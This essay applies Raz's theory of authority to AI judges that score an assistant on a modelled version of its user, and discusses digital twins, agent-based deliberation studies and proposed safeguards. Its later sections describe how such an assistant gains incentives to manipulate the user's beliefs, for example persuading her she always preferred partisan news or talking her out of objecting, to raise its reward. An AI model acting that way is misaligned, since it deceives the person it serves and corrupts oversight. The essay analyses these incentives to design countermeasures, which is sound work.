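In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers that authority has to serve the people under it. Under his normal justification thesis, a directive binds someone if she would do better at acting on the reasons she already has by following it than by working from those reasons herself. His independence condition excludes matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Raz also requires an authority to base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs, which he calls the dependence thesis.

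In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well will probably do better by following the board's rules than by making up her own, and it matters very little whether she decides about inflatables for herself. Raz adds that a binding rule replaces the reasons the board has already weighed, so she shouldn't weigh them again.

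A modelled judge scores the assistant rather than giving Mara orders, and she gets an evening of pop that she didn't choose. But the judge still does what Raz considers fundamental to authority. In a phrase that Owens quotes in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, it "removes the decision from one person to another". So we can ask whether she has reason to let its verdict stand.

Following the model may well help her act on her reasons when she is choosing among recordings she has never heard. The model can compare thousands of them, and she loses little by not doing so herself. A model fixed at her January values does worse on whether to play opera at all. If her reasons for choosing music are mainly about what she will enjoy, she serves them better by following her present taste. Such a model could predict the January ratings perfectly and still fail Raz's first test, which is whether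 following it helps her act on the reasons she has now.

News is a harder case because some of Mara's reasons there, such as understanding a new law correctly, don't depend on her ratings. A judge that reliably helped her to do that could pass the first test even if she disliked its verdicts, but it would still have to meet the independence condition. The Stanford entry describes government psychologists who could direct a man called Alf to better friends than he would choose alone, and suggests that he should choose anyway. Political opinions seem at least as personal as friendships. A defender could answer that an assistant that selects Mara's reading has already taken part of that decision from her. This is a good reason to stop rewarding the assistant for influencing her politics, which could be done by leaving news out of the score, but it doesn't show that a model should settle her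 political opinions.

On Raz's account, then, a judge's authority can vary by person and by subject. The same judge might have authority over Mara about recordings but not about newspapers, and might serve her neighbour badly on both. Since Peng's twins represented some groups worse than others, a company that installs one judge for everybody would have the weakest claim to authority over the users the judge predicts worst.

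The dependence thesis also bears on conflicts of interest. Suppose that partisan papers pay the company for each new reader. The company could favor those papers without openly adding a bonus to their score, because the mixed judge ranks partisan news first once the developers accept more than half of Mara's change in taste as invited. The evidence may be too weak to show whether the right share is above or below half, so the company could choose the profitable answer without falsifying anything. It would then be using the judge for its own reasons, when the judge is supposed to serve Mara's.

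Raz also came to hold that "to exist authorities must be knowable". Kirby (2017) writes in *The Service Conception* that this seems to require that people believe the authority meets the other conditions, and that a reasonable inquiry could confirm it. A secret judge would then have no authority over Mara, however accurate it was. Kirby argues that this requirement is incompatible with Raz's support for governments that promote good lives among citizens with false beliefs about what is good. Placani doubts that people can always meet this requirement, since someone may be unable to compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it herself, and this doubt applies directly to Mara's newspapers.

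### The right to demand, and the duty to answer

On Raz's account, who installed the judge matters little to whether it has authority. Kirby explains that consent can make the difference only in marginal cases, so a poor judge might lack authority even if Mara chose it, and a good one might have authority even if the company imposed it.

Stephen Darwall objects that a client who would make more money by following a financial adviser's instructions than by using her own judgment still doesn't owe the adviser obedience, and the adviser can't hold her to account for ignoring the instructions. Raz could answer that the independence condition covers this case, because people may manage their own finances. The philosopher Thomas Christiano's example is harder to answer. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would be worse at it than anyone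 else, and he can best slow production by doing exactly what they tell him. Following their orders helps him do what he has reason to do, yet it seems perverse to say they have authority over him.

Nathan Adams suggests also requiring that the authority be trustworthy and accept responsibility for its power over others. A company that trains an assistant on a model of Mara, but uses its terms of service to disclaim any responsibility for the model's mistakes, would fail Adams's test even if the model were usually right.

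The company might say that Mara accepts the judge by continuing to use the assistant. David Hume rejected a similar argument about citizens who stay in their country. He compared them to a man whom others have carried aboard a ship and who can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea. Mara can leave more easily, though she may lose a year of lessons and records. Lea Brilmayer raises another difficulty with the example of a window washer who swings into a boardroom and proposes a meeting. The directors' silence doesn't commit them, because he had no standing to propose one. The company can set terms for its own product, but it needs a further argument to treat Mara's silence as agreement about who judges her life.

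On other accounts, legitimacy depends on whether people can hold power to account. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks the companies running algorithmic systems are in effect governing. "Never before have so many people been subject to so much private authority," he says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*. He argues that people must be able to know about this power and challenge it, a requirement summarised in MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly calls for decisions to have reasons that people can understand, an identifiable author, and a real chance of reconsideration, because without these even correct decisions look arbitrary.

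That work is about what leads people to recognise a power as legitimate, not whether they should. The difference matters here because an assistant that shapes Mara's opinions could also shape her opinion of its judge. Developers also can't simply adopt an existing theory of legitimacy from politics. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) finds that philosophers have worked mainly on the state, and that their prevailing view fits automated decisions poorly.

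### Simulation without participation

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) discusses models of a particular person's thinking that others use to predict her, or that act in her name. In a hypothetical case from the paper, a clinic tries out possible treatments on a model of a patient, Diego, before changing his care. The model predicts that involving his family would help, but Diego says it would do harm. His therapist might treat the disagreement as a symptom that the model predicted, when it could be a sign that the model is wrong. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "epistemic authority shift" for cases like this, where other people come to trust a model of someone over what that person says about himself.

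They worry that the clinic will predict Diego when he should be taking part. They don't object to simulation itself, which may spare him a harmful experiment. An institution may prefer prediction because real participants are slower and can refuse. They also describe shadow twins, which are models made without the person's knowledge or meaningful agreement. Mara's brother has something close to a shadow twin.

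The European Union's data protection rules already address some of this by giving people rights over their data and over some fully automated decisions. But Diego could agree to the clinic's use of his records without realising that the clinic will simulate his reactions, and he can't easily correct an inference stored inside a model. The harm may also come before any formal decision, when the therapist starts to believe the model. A score that only trains Mara's assistant could go unnoticed in the same way. Diego's case is a hypothetical illustration of how participation could disappear, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

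*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public website that tries to keep people involved. An AI agent interviews each user and stores what it learns in a written memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent joins open discussions if it judges that it has enough information about them. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements, and may add one of its own. A voting rule then picks the winner. Users can read and change the memory, the opinions, the rankings and any statement their agent wrote, and the website recalculates the result after an edit. A weekly email points them to the contribution that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

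The agents' opinions were too alike. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745 within a discussion, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap suggests that the model's own tendencies were replacing the user's views.

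Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Language models judged the website's own method the most representative, based on the agents' profiles, but this doesn't show whether the users would have recognised the statement as theirs.

Users could correct their agents, but only eight of the 91 whose agents ran on the website ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some probably never looked. The website also had no way to distinguish revisions that corrected an agent's mistake from those that reflected a user's change of mind. Corrections that reached an agent's memory affected its future contributions but did not fix the same mistake in past ones, so users with the most active agents could have the most left to correct.

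### What simulated citizens get wrong

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested models that stand in for a public that, unlike Habermolt's users, gave no interviews. They gave language models 640 realistic profiles of Koreans and asked each to choose between two positions on eight policy questions. Across six models, the answers differed from national surveys by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. When the main model answered the original questionnaires, it picked the same pair of options for two profiles of the same sex, age group, education and region almost half the time, compared with 4% to 8% of the time for two real people with the same description.

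A second test used a real event, a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents per model from the records of people surveyed at the first stage, then had them read short summaries of both sides and debate in groups of six. The table gives the share in favour of resuming, among those who took a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Range across six models |
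|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After receiving information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After deliberating | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, but all six simulations ended with a majority against. The agents reached much the same positions when they couldn't see each other's arguments, so discussion had little to do with their changes of mind. The models used only five facts about each person, and their debate was much shorter than the panel's three-day session, so richer models may do better. But the agents gave reasons and answered each other, so the transcripts looked like good deliberation, and a reader could not have told from them that the result was wrong.

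### From a public to one person

Some of this applies directly to Mara. A counterfactual judge has to predict how her views would have changed without the assistant, and much of that change would have come from talking to friends. Jang's agents changed their minds for reasons other than what their peers told them. If a simulated Mara does the same, the developers can't rely on it to show how a year of conversations she never had would have affected her views.

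Taking part can also change what a person thinks, which is one of the usual arguments for deliberation. Low and colleagues point out that their system leaves most of the deliberation to agents. If a model answers for Mara every time, she may never need to work out what she thinks of the papers she reads.

The democratic justification for overruling someone carries over much less well to models. Citizens have to share laws even though they disagree about them, and a fair vote gives each of them an equal say. On democratic accounts, the losers should accept the result because defying it would treat their fellow citizens as inferiors. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that Raz's account leaves this out because it depends only on how good the decisions are. If Mara defies a model of herself that overrules her plans, she disregards no fellow citizen's vote, and nobody else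 has an equal claim to decide how she spends her evening. A public body could therefore win a vote to have a model judge something that citizens must share, such as a library's opening hours, and still have no comparable claim to have one judge their private reading.

### Safeguards and the incentives they create

These arguments support five safeguards, which a company could adopt now. Some of them let the actual person affect the score, which also gives the assistant a reason to influence her.

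The company should tell Mara that a model is judging for her, whose values it represents and when they date from. This answers the objection to secret power and meets Raz's requirement that authority be knowable. Telling her doesn't by itself create an incentive for the assistant, because a fixed judge gives the same ratings whether or not she knows about it. But if she might reject the judge once she knows about it, the assistant has a stake in how she is told, so the company should write the message.

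**Access to the verdict.** Mara should be able to see that the model rated last night 3 when she rated it 17. Otherwise she can't tell that anything has overridden her. But like Diego, she may start to believe the model about herself. Asking for her rating before showing her the model's would help. If the judge is fixed, her reaction can't change the score. But if the developers refit the judge to her later answers, the verdicts she sees also influence those answers, and the assistant can gain by choosing evenings whose verdicts will shift her answers.

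Bonagiri and colleagues think people should have a right to object that a model doesn't represent them, is out of date or has gone beyond its permitted use, without having to prove a technical fault. This right most directly answers the charge that the scheme gives Mara's judgment no authority, but it also most clearly brings back the assistant's incentive to influence her. If she may correct errors in the January record but not update it, the assistant can gain by persuading her that she always preferred partisan news. If the developers accept her correction and enter her present news ratings as her January ones, the best evening's score rises from 13 points to 15.

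Her objection could instead remove news from the score. The best evening would then earn only the 6 points for pop, so the assistant would have a reason to talk her out of objecting. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward can deal with both cases. With 30 evenings left, the developers would deduct 60 points after the change to the record, or add 210 after news leaves the score, to keep the assistant's expected total at 390. They should also check a claimed error against evidence from before the assistant arrived, such as her old subscriptions. Since so few of Habermolt's users revised anything, the company can't treat her silence as agreement.

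**Independent audit.** Mara can't test whether the model predicts people like her accurately, or whether the developers had good grounds for accepting more than half of her change in taste. An auditor with access to the data, the model versions and the training records could test both. That answers the objection that the judge may not serve her at all, but measuring accuracy can't settle how much deciding for herself should matter. An audit that relies on records gives the assistant nothing to gain from her, whereas asking users how satisfied they are and training on the answers would again give it something to gain from what she says.

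An organisation that earns nothing from what Mara reads should run the judge and settle its disputed parameters. This answers the objection based on the dependence thesis and gives the assistant no new incentive to influence her. The separation can still fail if the company hires the organisation and can replace it, because the organisation then has a financial reason to make the judge lenient. The company could also keep the independent judge and add a second reward for renewed subscriptions, so the separation has to cover everything used to train the assistant. It should also cover later uses of the model. Diego's clinic might have no stake in his answers, but an insurer would have one if it obtained the same model to predict whether he will follow his treatment.
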